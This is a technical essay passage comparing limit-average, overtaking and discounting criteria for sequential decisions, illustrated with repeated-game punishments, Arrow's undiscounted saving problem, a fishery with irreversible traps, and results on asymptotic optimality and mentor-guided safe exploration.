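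### Advantages that shrink toward zero

A limit-average agent is indifferent between the stream 1, 1, 1, … and the stream 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …, which is lower by $1/t$ in every period $t$. An overtaking agent would accept any finite loss to get the first stream instead of the second, because the total shortfall grows without bound.

Making up a loss can take a very long time. After $T$ periods the total advantage is about $\ln T + 0.58$, so each additional unit of loss multiplies the time needed by about 2.7. The table compares this case with an advantage that shrinks more slowly and one that shrinks faster.

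| Advantage in period $t$ | Total advantage | Periods to repay a loss of 10 | Periods to repay a loss of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt{t}$ | grows without bound | 33 | about 2,600 |
| $1/t$ | grows without bound | about 12,400 | about $1.5 \times 10^{43}$ |
| $1/t^2$ | approaches 1.64 | never | never |

A limit-average agent would be indifferent in all three cases, whatever the loss. An overtaking agent would accept a loss of 100 for an advantage of $1/t$ but refuse a loss of 2 for an advantage of $1/t^2$.

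Choices between stationary policies in a finite MDP never involve an advantage of $1/t$, because, as Jonsson notes, the policies' reward streams approach their repeating patterns exponentially fast.

### Punishing a rival for a finite time

The two kinds of agent also behave differently toward other players. In an infinitely repeated game, the same players face the same choices in every period and remember what everyone did before. They can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who breaks an agreement. The threat is credible only if carrying it out is in the punisher's interest. Game theorists therefore require a "perfect equilibrium", in which no player can gain by departing from the plan after any history, even one in which someone has already cheated.

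Suppose two firms agree to keep prices high, and each earns 3 per period. A firm that secretly undercuts the other earns 5 for one period. The other firm can retaliate by flooding the market, which holds the cheater to 1 per period and leaves the flooding firm with 0. If the other firm doesn't retaliate in a period meant for punishment, it earns 2.

Two periods of flooding are enough to deter cheating. Under that plan, a firm that cheats at every opportunity earns 5, 1, 1, 5, 1, 1, …, averaging about 2.33 instead of 3.

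If the firms are limit-average agents, the threat is credible. The punishing firm earns 0, 0, 3, 3, … if it floods the market and 2, 2, 3, 3, … if it does not, and both streams have a long-run average of 3. Refusing to punish raises a player's payoff in only finitely many periods, so it does not improve the average. *Repeated Games* uses this fact to prove that limit-average players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on that player.

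A limit-average firm that cheats is also indifferent to a finite punishment. If it cheats once and then suffers two periods of flooding, it still averages 3. The threat therefore deters only a firm that would cheat again and again.

The punishment does hurt an overtaking firm. Cheating once yields 5, 1, 1 instead of 3, 3, 3, a permanent loss of 2. But the punishing firm also permanently loses 4 by flooding the market rather than doing nothing. If there is no penalty for failing to punish, an overtaking firm will not carry out the threat, so its rival can cheat without being punished.

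*Equilibrium in supergames with the overtaking criterion* (Rubinstein, 1979) studies repeated games between overtaking players. The equilibria need a further layer of threats, which *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) describes. If a player fails to punish, the others punish that player long enough to make the failure unprofitable. Any of them who fails to do so becomes the next target, and so on without end.

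In the example, each threat has to be longer than the one it enforces. A firm that might skip a two-period punishment must be threatened with three periods of flooding. Its rival will flood for three periods only if threatened with five, and the next threats last 8, 12 and 18 periods. Overtaking firms would carry out any of these punishments, because each is finite and the return to 3 per period afterwards eventually makes up for the loss.

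A discounting firm with a discount factor of 0.9 would not flood the market for 12 periods to punish a rival. If it did and then earned 3 forever, its discounted sum would be about 8.5. If it refused, it would get 11, even if its rival responded by flooding the market forever. According to *Repeated Games*, this problem arises when punishing hurts the punisher more than the player being punished.

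Some threats work for all three kinds of player. If the game has an outcome from which no player would want to deviate even in a single round, the players can threaten to switch to it permanently. This threat can sustain only agreements that everyone prefers to that outcome.

Limit-average players may also refuse to punish if the consequences never end. Under tit-for-tat, each player copies the other's last move, so a single act of cheating starts an endless alternation of cheating and retaliation. Rasmusen points out that a player who does not discount would rather ignore the first offense and return to cooperation. This applies even to a limit-average player, because the endless alternation lowers the long-run average.

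Fudenberg and Maskin observe that limit-average players can sustain more outcomes than overtaking players, because a deviation benefits a limit-average player only if it raises the player's payoff in infinitely many periods. Suppose an agreement gives one firm exactly 1 per period, the level to which flooding would hold it. Then no punishment can cancel what the firm gains by cheating once. An overtaking firm would therefore cheat, but the agreement can last with a limit-average firm, which has no reason to cheat for a one-time gain.

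## How long a sacrifice each agent accepts

An overtaking firm will flood its market at a loss for 18 periods, or for 18 million, if high prices then return for good. To compare its patience with that of other agents, this section uses a standard sacrifice, in which an agent exchanges a constant reward stream for one that is $L$ lower per period for $N$ periods and then $e$ higher per period forever. The workshop owner who overhauls a worn machine makes this sacrifice with $L$, $N$ and $e$ all equal to 1.

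### Losing for a while to gain forever

Once the loss is over, the agent's lead over the constant stream after $T$ periods is

$$-NL + (T-N)\,e .$$

The lead becomes positive when $T$ exceeds the break-even time, $N(1 + L/e)$. If $e = L$, an agent that loses for 1,000 periods breaks even after 2,000 periods, counted from the start. If $L = 1$ and $e = 0.01$, it breaks even after 101,000. With periods of one day, the agent in the second case would lose for less than three years and break even about 277 years after the start.

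An agent that gives every reward full weight but knows it will stop at date $T$ accepts only if $T$ is later than the repayment time. An overtaking agent has no final date, so it accepts whenever $e$ is positive. A limit-average agent also accepts, because the average lead approaches $e$ whatever $N$ and $L$ are.

For a discounting agent, the loss is worth $L(1-\gamma^N)/(1-\gamma)$ and the later gain is worth $e\gamma^N/(1-\gamma)$. The gain is larger if $\gamma^N(L+e) > L$, which is the same as

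$$N < \frac{\ln(1+e/L)}{-\ln\gamma}.$$

The right-hand side grows without bound as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For any given $N$, $L$ and $e$, an agent with any discount factor close enough to 1 therefore accepts the sacrifice, and so does a Blackwell optimal agent.

| Agent | Accepts if | Longest loss accepted, $L=1$, $e=1$ | Longest loss accepted, $L=1$, $e=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit-average | $e > 0$ | no limit | no limit |
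| Overtaking | $e > 0$ | no limit | no limit |
| Blackwell optimal | $e > 0$ | no limit | no limit |
| Discounting, $\gamma = 0.99$ | $N < \ln(1+e/L)/(-\ln\gamma)$ | 68 periods | none |
| Discounting, $\gamma = 0.9999$ | $N < \ln(1+e/L)/(-\ln\gamma)$ | 6,931 periods | 99 periods |
| Undiscounted, stops at $T = 10{,}000$ | $T > N(1+L/e)$ | 4,999 periods | 99 periods |

An agent with discount factor $\gamma = 0.99$ will not accept a loss of 1 in one period to gain 0.01 in every period after it, because it values all those future gains at only 0.99. To accept a loss of 1 in each of 1,000 periods for the same perpetual gain, it would need $\gamma$ above about 0.99999.

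The longest loss a discounter accepts grows only logarithmically with the gain that follows, because each further period of waiting multiplies the value of everything after it by $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L = 1$, raising $e$ from 1 to a million extends the longest acceptable loss from 68 periods to 1,374.

The last two rows of the table describe agents with the same expected lifetime, because a discount factor of 0.9999 corresponds to a 1-in-10,000 chance of termination each period. When $e = 1$, the agent with the uncertain end accepts a longer loss than the agent with the fixed end, because it may stop before it has suffered the whole loss and it may keep collecting the gain long past period 10,000.

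Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) prove in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that every finite MDP has a "Blackwell discount factor" below 1, and that any policy that is optimal for a larger discount factor is also Blackwell optimal. A patient enough discounter therefore behaves like a Blackwell optimal agent in any one finite MDP. The table is consistent with this theorem because a longer sacrifice is a different MDP, with more states to track how much of the loss remains. If $L = e$, the discount factor must exceed 0.5 for the discounter to accept a loss of one period, 0.9931 for 100 periods and 0.99993 for 10,000, and no discount factor below 1 is high enough for every $N$.

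### When the gain does not last

If the agent receives a single prize $B$ right after the $N$ periods of loss, instead of a permanent gain, and then returns to its constant stream, the two plans differ in only finitely many periods. A limit-average agent is therefore indifferent between them, whatever the sizes of the prize and the loss.

An overtaking agent accepts only if $B$ exceeds the total loss, $NL$. For a loss of 1 in each of 1,000 periods, $B$ must therefore be more than 1,000. Discounting agents require more, about 1,052 if $\gamma = 0.9999$ and about 2.3 million if $\gamma = 0.99$.

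Its unlimited patience therefore depends on the gain being permanent. The agent refuses to lose 1,000 in total for a gain of 0.01 per period over 99,999 periods, because the gain adds up to only 999.99. Yet it would accept the same loss, spread over 1,000 periods, for a gain of one billionth per period forever, even though that gain takes about a trillion periods to offset the loss.

Limit-average and overtaking agents both accept a finite sacrifice for even a small chance of a permanent gain. If the sacrifice has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an endless gain of $e$ per period and otherwise produces nothing, the expected gain is $e$ divided by a million in every later period. A gain that is sure to begin but has a fixed chance of ending in each period is much less attractive. With $e = 0.01$ and a 1-in-50,000 chance of ending, its expected total is 500, so an overtaking agent would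 not give up 1,000 for it. A limit-average agent would be indifferent to the trade.

### How much an undiscounted nation would save

Economists know the standard sacrifice as a problem about saving. A nation that saves more consumes less now and can consume more later, and a planner who refuses to discount has to decide how much saving is enough. Ramsey solved a simple version in 1928. Kenneth Arrow returned to the problem in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995), a lecture prompted by the debate over climate policy.

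In this model, capital $K$ yields an income of $\alpha K$ per year, with a constant return $\alpha$. The nation saves a share $s$ of its income and consumes the rest. The utility of consuming $c$ is

$$U(c) = \frac{c^{1-\theta}}{1-\theta}, \qquad \theta > 1 .$$

The number $\theta$ is the elasticity of marginal utility, so when consumption rises by 1 percent, the value of one more unit falls by about $\theta$ percent. Utility is negative and rises toward zero as consumption grows, so zero is Ramsey's Bliss, and the nation minimizes its total shortfall from it.

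1. Saving a share $s$ makes capital, income and consumption all grow at the rate $s\alpha$. Consumption at time $t$ is $(1-s)\alpha K_0 e^{s\alpha t}$, where $K_0$ is the initial capital.
2. The shortfall is $c^{-(\theta-1)}/(\theta-1)$. It therefore shrinks at the rate $(\theta-1)s\alpha$, and its total over all time is the initial shortfall divided by that rate.
3. Leaving out everything that does not depend on $s$, the total is proportional to $1/\left[s(1-s)^{\theta-1}\right]$.
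4. This is smallest when $1/s = (\theta-1)/(1-s)$, which gives $s = 1/\theta$.

These steps compare only constant saving rates, but a rate that varies over time does no better. The Keynes–Ramsey rule sets the return on capital equal to the discount rate plus $\theta$ times the growth rate of consumption. *Generations playing a Chichilnisky game* (Asheim and Ekeland, 2014) derives this rule for a more general model. Without discounting, consumption must grow at $\alpha/\theta$, and a saving rate of $1/\theta$ produces that growth.

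The share of income saved does not depend on the return $\alpha$, so a more productive economy grows faster but saves the same share. Arrow cites estimates that $\theta$ is 1.5 or less, so the nation should save at least two thirds of its income.

With $\theta = 1.5$ and a return of 5 percent, a nation that could consume 100 every year forever instead starts at 33, and its consumption grows by 3.3 percent a year. Its consumption passes 100 after about 33 years. After about 73 years, its running total of utility passes what it would have been from consuming 100 every year, and the lead then grows without bound.

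An overtaking planner will accept only a saving rate of two thirds, while a limit-average planner is indifferent between saving 1 percent and saving 99 percent. Any constant saving rate between 0 and 100 percent makes consumption grow forever, so utility approaches zero and its long-run average is zero, which is better than the average from saving nothing. The limit average permits much harsher treatment of early generations than overtaking does, but it never requires more than a token amount of saving.

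With a discount rate of $\rho$ per year, the Keynes–Ramsey rule gives a saving rate of $(\alpha-\rho)/(\theta\alpha)$. For a return of 5 percent:

| Elasticity $\theta$ | No discounting | Discount rate of 1% | Discount rate of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 53% | 27% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | 25% | 20% | 10% |

### Does this ask too much of early generations?

Arrow thought so, and he began with a starker case than the growth model. An economy produces only perishable goods, so nobody can invest. Then the first generation alone gets an opportunity to give up some of its income, and each unit it gives up yields a small amount in every later period, forever. This is a standard sacrifice that lasts one generation. Under the undiscounted criterion, it is always better for the first generation to give up more, until it has given up its entire income, and Arrow calls this unacceptable.

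Arrow argues that a suitable ranking should guide choice among any physically possible options, realistic or not. This is his answer to the objection that the example is artificial, since an investment open to one generation should be open to later ones too. He also finds the required sacrifice too large even in the growth model, where every generation can invest. There he calls a saving rate of two thirds "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation." He concludes that planners should discount future utility, tentatively at about 1 percent a year.

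Discounting future welfare at 1 percent does little to relieve the strain he describes. At a return of 5 percent and an elasticity of 1.5, it lowers the saving rate only from 67 to 53 percent.

Arrow named this objection the "weak Koopmans argument" after the economist Tjalling Koopmans. He also attributed a stronger argument to Koopmans, close to Diamond's impossibility result for impartial rankings. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern examined both attributions in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (2018). They point out that Koopmans's 1960 paper set out to define an individual consumer's impatience, and they doubt that he meant his results to apply to a planner acting for all of society.

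Koopmans wrote about the burden on early generations more mildly than Arrow did. In his Nobel lecture, Koopmans (1975) explained that a lower discount rate eventually leads to more capital and higher consumption, but to lower consumption now and in the near future. Discounting denies countless later generations a permanent improvement because the present would have to give up a great deal for it. "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin," he concluded. He was excusing planners who discount without accusing those who refuse to, and Arrow quotes Koopmans's stated "ethical preference for neutrality" between generations.

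In a 1965 paper, Koopmans argued that the problem of growth is too unfamiliar for anyone to choose a criterion before seeing what plans it leads to. His own results gave him reason to be careful. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he found that a planner can avoid discounting if the population is constant or if each generation counts by its welfare per head. But if the population grows forever and every person counts equally, no optimal plan exists without a positive discount rate. According to the Nobel lecture, that rate must be at least 3 percent if the population grows 3 percent a year.

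Ending the calculation after a century does not solve this problem, because the planner then concentrates consumption near the end of the century and runs capital down to whatever minimum the plan prescribes. A fixed horizon thus limits the sacrifices an agent accepts, but gives the agent no reason of its own to preserve anything for afterward.

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999) offers a different ground for the objection. It treats justice between generations and time preference in separate sections, and the complaint about sacrifice belongs under justice. At the start of the book, Rawls states the general principle that a larger sum of advantages for many people does not justify sacrifices imposed on a few. In Arrow's example, the few are one generation and the many are an endless series of generations.

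Rawls instead proposes a "just savings principle". According to a chapter abstract in *The Oxford Handbook of Intergenerational Ethics* (2021), it directs a society to save to create and maintain just institutions, with the burdens shared fairly between generations. A society can reach that goal, whereas the planner in the growth model keeps saving two thirds of its income however rich it becomes.

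The principle has less force if the same individual bears the loss and enjoys the gain. A person who studies for ten years to earn more for forty imposes the loss on no one else. The objection that a standard sacrifice is unfair therefore depends on who lives in the early periods, which cannot be determined from the reward stream alone.

### Where the fault may lie

Someone who rejects a saving rate of two thirds has several things to blame besides the refusal to discount.

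One way to reduce the sacrifice is to raise $\theta$ in the utility function. With $\theta = 1.5$, an extra unit of consumption for someone ten times richer than people today counts for about 3 percent of what it counts for today. With $\theta = 4$ it counts for 0.01 percent, and the undiscounted saving rate falls to 25 percent. If the objection is that poor generations should not toil for rich ones, a higher $\theta$ captures it directly. Discounting does so only indirectly, and it also reduces the weight of later generations that turn out to be poor.

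Asheim and Ekeland make a similar distinction. They describe an undiscounted planner's duty to save for better-off generations as "essentially unlimited". Maximin, the rule of doing the best for the worst-off generation, imposes no such duty. But both criteria help later generations that are worse off than the present one, and discounting may not. Asheim and Ekeland would prefer a planner who conserves resources for poorer descendants without saving as much for richer ones.

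Changing the utility function does not help with the standard sacrifice, because its rewards already measure how much each period's outcome is worth, including any adjustment for wealth. If $e$ is positive after that adjustment, the endless gain still outweighs any finite loss.

The growth model may also be at fault. *Semaine d'étude sur le rôle de l'analyse économétrique*, the 1965 proceedings of a 1963 study week, records a discussion in which one participant considered the view that conflicts with growth models should make us change our ethical notions. He preferred to say "that there is something wrong with the model". The assumption that the return stays constant however much capital accumulates is easy to question. In the model of Koopmans's Nobel lecture, the return falls until additional capital adds nothing to net output. A planner who does not discount the future still builds up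 capital toward that level, but net saving falls toward zero as the economy approaches it.

Koopmans also described an economy with no productive capital. People need a resource they cannot replace, and humanity ends when it runs out. An undiscounted planner gives everyone who lives the same amount, so the first generation sacrifices no more than the last. A discounting planner gives more to those who come early, and the resource runs out sooner. The heavy burden in the growth model comes from combining equal weights with an investment that keeps yielding returns.

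Real investments do not yield gains forever, if only because humanity may die out. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, propose weighting each generation by the probability that it will exist, given hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. People who exist count equally whenever they live. With a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000, the standard sacrifice is acceptable for at most 692 years if the yearly gain equals the yearly loss, and for at most 9 years if the gain is a hundredth of the loss. Extinction risk therefore solves the problem of the endless gain, but it leaves most of Arrow's complaint about saving unanswered. The same risk lowers the saving rate in the growth model only from 67 to 65 percent, at a return of 5 percent and an elasticity of 1.5.

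The philosopher Derek Parfit argued, and later restated with the economist Tyler Cowen, that the objection to excessive sacrifice rests on a limit to what morality can demand, not on time. In his view, people who think the present generation should not save two thirds of its income believe that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount for others. They would believe the same about sacrifices for strangers alive today. He called a discount rate on future welfare indefensible, because a mere difference in timing is "morally neutral".

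Discounting is a poor substitute for a limit on sacrifice because it also affects choices that involve no extra sacrifice. Suppose the same sum, spent now, could prevent either a disaster in ten years or one a hundred times worse in a thousand years. A planner with a yearly discount factor of 0.99 would prevent the smaller disaster, because its discounted weight is 0.90, compared with 0.004 for the larger one. A limit on sacrifice would not produce that choice, since both options require the same spending.

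Arrow moved some way toward this view at the end of his lecture, where he suggests that people may give their own interests extra weight while accepting that everyone counts equally from an impartial standpoint. Each generation would then maximize its own utility plus the utilities of all later generations, giving theirs less weight. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, likewise suspects that philosophers who reject time preference have overlooked reasons of this kind, which depend on who is acting. Parfit had objected that such reasons don't justify discounting grave harms to later people. For example, someone may be free to keep money that would help a stranger, but not to poison the stranger's well.

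Giving extra weight to one's own generation also doesn't limit the standard sacrifice. If the first generation counts its own loss a thousand times over, the loss is still finite, and an endless gain of any fixed size, added up without discounting, still exceeds it. Repayment takes roughly a thousand times longer. The generation would refuse only if it capped the loss it would accept, or if its weight on later gains shrank fast enough for their weighted sum to stay finite.

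Arrow derives a limit on sacrifice from a different argument. No generation controls its successors, and each can spend the capital it inherits, so an early generation cannot guarantee a permanent gain by saving. A generation that saves must predict how much the next one will pass on. Arrow concludes that the resulting path of saving looks roughly as if someone had discounted the future at a constant rate, even though no generation does.

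## When a finite stretch changes the long run

A limit-average agent accepts a standard sacrifice only because it raises the reward in every later period. The phrase "indifferent to finite behavior" can obscure such lasting effects. The agent's actions in a finite stretch can completely determine its long-run average by changing later rewards, even though the rewards within the stretch never affect that average.

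### A fishery with four states

Suppose a fleet has sole use of a fishing ground. The stock of fish is high, medium, low or collapsed, and in each period the fleet fishes lightly, fishes hard or rests. The table gives the reward for each choice and what happens to the stock.

| Stock | Fish lightly | Fish hard | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5, stays high | 8, falls to medium | 0, stays high |
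| Medium | 3, stays medium | 6, falls to low | 0, rises to high |
| Low | 1, stays low | 4, collapses | 0, rises to medium |
| Collapsed | 0, stays collapsed | 0, stays collapsed | 0, stays collapsed |

The fleet gets its best long-run average, 5, by keeping the stock high and fishing lightly. Alternating between hard fishing and rest yields 8, 0, 8, 0, …, which averages 4.

Suppose the fleet starts with a high stock, fishes hard for two periods, and then fishes lightly at a low stock for 1,000 periods. It then rests for two periods and fishes lightly at a high stock forever. Its total reward is 4,006 lower than if it had fished lightly from the start. An overtaking agent counts that loss, but a limit-average agent ignores it because the long-run average is still 5.

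Now suppose the fleet fishes hard for three periods instead of two. It earns 8, 6 and 4, for a total of 18, compared with 15 from steady light fishing. Then the stock collapses and the fleet earns nothing more, so the one extra period of hard fishing lowers its long-run average from 5 to 0.

The collapsed stock is a trap, a state or set of states that an agent cannot leave once it has entered. A trap can be good. In the workshop, a sound machine never wears out, so soundness is also a trap, one the owner does well to enter. A limit-average agent judges a trap by the best average it can get inside.

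### Environments without traps

An MDP is fully reachable, or "communicating", if from every state some policy gives the agent a chance of reaching every other state. If the agent could not fish hard at a low stock, the other three states of the fishery would form an MDP of this kind. Some authors call such environments "ergodic", but usage varies. Ryabko and Hutter's *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) calls an MDP ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) uses the word for the narrowest of four nested classes of MDP.

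In a fully reachable MDP with finitely many states and actions, nothing an agent does for a finite time changes the best average it can still achieve. The proof has four steps.

1. Among all stationary policies and starting states, pick the pair with the highest gain. Call that starting state "home". Policies that depend on the date or the history cannot do better, a standard result that Wang and Si (2026) restate in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*.
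2. However the agent behaves for $N$ periods, it ends up in some state. If there are $n$ states, it has some chance of getting home from there in fewer than $n$ periods. Let $p$ be the smallest such chance for any state.
3. If an attempt to get home fails, the agent can try again from wherever it is. Each attempt takes fewer than $n$ periods and succeeds with probability at least $p$, so the expected journey takes at most $n/p$ periods.
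4. Once home, the agent follows the best policy. The first $N$ periods and the journey cost it a finite expected amount, which doesn't affect the long-run average, so the agent achieves the highest gain.

The limit on the journey doesn't depend on $N$. In the fishery, a fleet that has overfished for a century still needs only two periods of rest, provided the stock has not collapsed.

The result holds whenever the best achievable average is the same from every state, even without full reachability. In the workshop, that average is 2 whether the machine is worn or sound.

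Ryabko and Hutter, who judge agents by their long-run average reward, call an environment "recoverable" if the best average is still achievable after any finite sequence of actions. With infinitely many states, an environment can be recoverable and still penalize repeated mistakes. In a simple version of their example, an agent walks along an endless row of slot machines, one machine per period. The first machine always pays 1 and the others pay nothing. After walking $n$ steps away from the first machine, the agent needs $n$ steps to get back.

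Any single detour leaves the long-run average at 1. But if the agent keeps making detours, each as long as everything before it, its running average keeps falling to 1/2 or lower. This is a problem for an agent that must keep checking whether the other machines are worth using. Ryabko and Hutter therefore also require recovery to be quick compared with the length of the mistake. For any countable collection of environments that meet this condition, they construct a single policy that achieves the best possible average in each one.

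### Planning around known traps

When an MDP contains traps, the best achievable average can differ from state to state. If $\alpha(s)$ is the best average from state $s$, it satisfies

$$\alpha(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\alpha(s'),$$

where $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The equation contains no rewards for the present period. It requires the agent to choose an action that keeps the expected best average as high as it was.

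In the fishery, $\alpha$ is 5 at a high, medium or low stock and 0 after a collapse. A limit-average planner that knows the table therefore never fishes hard at a low stock, even if doing so earned a million instead of 4. It would also turn down a million to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of collapse, because that chance lowers its expected average from 5 to 4.999995.

A discounting planner can be less careful. With any discount factor below 0.5, it fishes hard three times in a row and destroys the stock, even though it predicts this outcome exactly.

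Keeping $\alpha$ high isn't enough for a good average. A fleet that rests forever never endangers the stock, but it earns nothing. Wang and Si rule out such policies with a second equation, which does include the rewards.

A limit-average planner also has reason to limit how long it runs a risk. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without anyone resetting them, deals with irreversible failures such as a robot dropping an object out of reach. It notes that if the chance of such a failure never falls below some fixed positive level, the agent eventually fails with probability 1.

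Suppose a fishing method carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of collapse in every period. A fleet that uses it forever has a long-run average of 0. A fleet that uses it for 1,000 periods and then switches to safe light fishing at a high stock has a 37 percent chance of avoiding collapse, so its expected average is about 1.84.

If no safe method exists, every policy has an average of 0, as in a game that always ends, so a limit-average planner has no reason not to destroy the stock at once.

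### When the agent does not know where the traps are

So far the agent has known the consequences of its actions. Wang and Si show how much this knowledge matters with an example that has one starting state and two traps. One trap gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other gives 0. The agent has one action for each trap, but it doesn't know which action leads to which trap. A planner with the correct model gets an average of 1. Without that model, no policy can guarantee an expected average above 1/2, which the agent gets by tossing a coin. The agent chooses only once, so it can't use the result to choose better.

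Learning theorists usually measure an agent's success by its regret, the difference between its total reward and that of a well-informed policy. If regret grows more slowly than time, the average shortfall per period approaches zero. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that no agent can guarantee this when there may be traps, unless it has further help or knowledge.

Ryabko and Hutter consider a weaker requirement, which is that an agent achieve the average still possible after the worst possible finite history. In the fishery that average is 0, so guaranteeing it is worthless.

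A more common weakening is asymptotic optimality, defined in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011). Let $h_t$ be everything that happened before period $t$, $V^\pi(h_t)$ the discounted value of following policy $\pi$ from then on, and $V^*(h_t)$ the highest value that any policy could still achieve. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the values are scaled to the same range.

- A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if $V^*(h_t) - V^\pi(h_t)$ approaches zero in every environment in a given class.
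- It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the running average of that difference approaches zero. The agent may then go on making serious mistakes forever, but in a shrinking share of periods.

Both values are calculated from the agent's present position, regardless of how it got there. If a fleet destroys its stock in the third period, the most it can earn from then on is zero, which is also what it does earn. The difference between the two values is therefore zero, and the fleet counts as acting optimally. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this consequence and think it is probably unavoidable for agents that learn in environments with traps.

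Neither the limit average nor asymptotic optimality depends on the rewards of any finite past, but only the limit average depends on the lasting effects of that past. Measured from the first period, the fleet's average is 0 when it could have been 5.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) show in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that an asymptotically optimal agent's average shortfall approaches zero if the agent can recover from any early conduct and its discounting meets some technical conditions. If the agent can't recover, even the best discounted policy may fall short forever, as the impatient fleet does.

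Conversely, an agent can have the best possible long-run average without being strongly asymptotically optimal. Suppose it pulls the worse of two levers in periods 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better one in all others. Its long-run average is the best possible, but its discounted value drops each time it is about to pull the worse lever.

### Why an agent that must always succeed tries everything

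An agent can be asymptotically optimal even after a disaster. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that if an agent is guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every environment that a computer could simulate, then, under an assumption about the true environment, it will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

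Their theorem takes rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and makes a "No Heaven" assumption, which is that no course of action in the agent's actual environment leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause or witness the event, or reach a point after which the event is inaccessible.

An event remains accessible, in the theorem's sense, if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which the agent could follow a certain policy for a fixed number of periods and have at least some fixed chance of causing the event. Otherwise it becomes inaccessible. The theorem is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, because for them it covers only opportunities that recur in a positive share of periods.

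The proof works by imagining a hidden reward.

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action nine times and then never again, although it keeps having the opportunity.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical except that a tenth attempt would bring maximal rewards forever. Since the agent never makes that attempt, it sees exactly the same things in both environments and behaves the same way.
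3. In the second environment, its value stays below the maximum that it could reach with one more attempt. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the starting assumption.
4. The agent must therefore try every course of action infinitely often, for as long as the opportunity keeps recurring. If each attempt has at least a 1 percent chance of causing some event, the chance that the event has not happened after 500 attempts is below 0.7 percent, and it keeps shrinking toward zero.

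Cohen and colleagues apply the theorem to the event that the agent is destroyed. It then implies that the agent either is eventually destroyed or loses every recurring opportunity to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced real-world agent that could find no way to destroy itself would have lost most of its abilities.

The theorem doesn't establish that second step. Cohen and colleagues concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself. In the fishery, a regulator could confiscate the gear for hard fishing. A collapse would then be inaccessible, but the fleet could still earn 5 per period forever. "Incapacitated" is fair only where removing an agent's means of self-destruction would also remove its means of doing most other things.

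The destructive exploration comes from the requirement to succeed in every computable environment, however implausible. An agent that weighs environments by their probability can decide that an experiment is not worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second action gives 0 until an unknown date and 1 from then on, with an even chance that the date never comes. If the agent tries the second action in period 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. With a discount factor of 0.9, another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, compared with 0.5 for staying with the safe action, so the agent does better to stop exploring.

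### Would a limit-average agent explore recklessly?

The agents in the theorem discount future rewards, but the proof hardly depends on discounting. An agent required to achieve the best average still available to it in every computable environment would also have to keep trying everything, for the same reason.

A limit-average agent need not meet that requirement and may simply maximize its expected long-run average, given its beliefs about the environment. In the example with the safe action, it would explore more than the discounting agent. Each failed attempt loses it 1/2 once, while success would raise its average from 1/2 to 1. It could repeat the experiment forever, in every period whose number is a perfect square, without lowering its average.

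A finite stretch of behavior can change the long-run average when the environment contains traps. Suppose an untried action has a 1 percent chance of raising the average from 1/2 to 1 forever and a 2 percent chance of lowering it to 0 forever. Taking the action lowers the expected average by 0.005, so the agent doesn't take it. If the two chances were swapped, the agent would take the action even if trying it lost a million units of reward.

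A limit-average agent therefore ignores temporary losses and tries to avoid permanent ones, as far as its beliefs allow it to tell them apart. If it wrongly believes that the fish will always come back, it has no reason to avoid fishing hard when the stock is low. A discounting agent with the same false belief could make the same mistake, but it would count the rewards it lost while the stock recovered.

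### Learning from a mentor

An agent can avoid some traps without trial and error if it gets help from someone who knows where they are. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. The rest of the time, it maximizes expected discounted reward according to its own beliefs.

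Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of Mentee handing over control approaches zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would. This comparison starts from Mentee's present position, so Mentee would still meet the standard after falling into a trap that the mentor could not escape either. They say they have no overall guarantee of safety, because Mentee could still destroy itself while acting on mistaken beliefs.

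Mentee was tested in a simulated grid of 100 cells, where each cell had a 20 percent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. Other cells contained dispensers that often gave a reward of 1. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. It handed control to the mentor in about 7 percent of steps.

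The other agents explored until they fell into traps. But they had no mentor, so the test mainly shows the value of a mentor who knows where every trap is. A human mentor in a new environment might not know where the traps are.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee that does count early disasters. The agent and the mentor start in the same state and follow their own paths, and the agent's regret is the mentor's total reward minus its own. If the mentor reaches a state with a reward of 1 in every period while the agent gets stuck in one with a reward of 0, the agent's regret grows by 1 each period.

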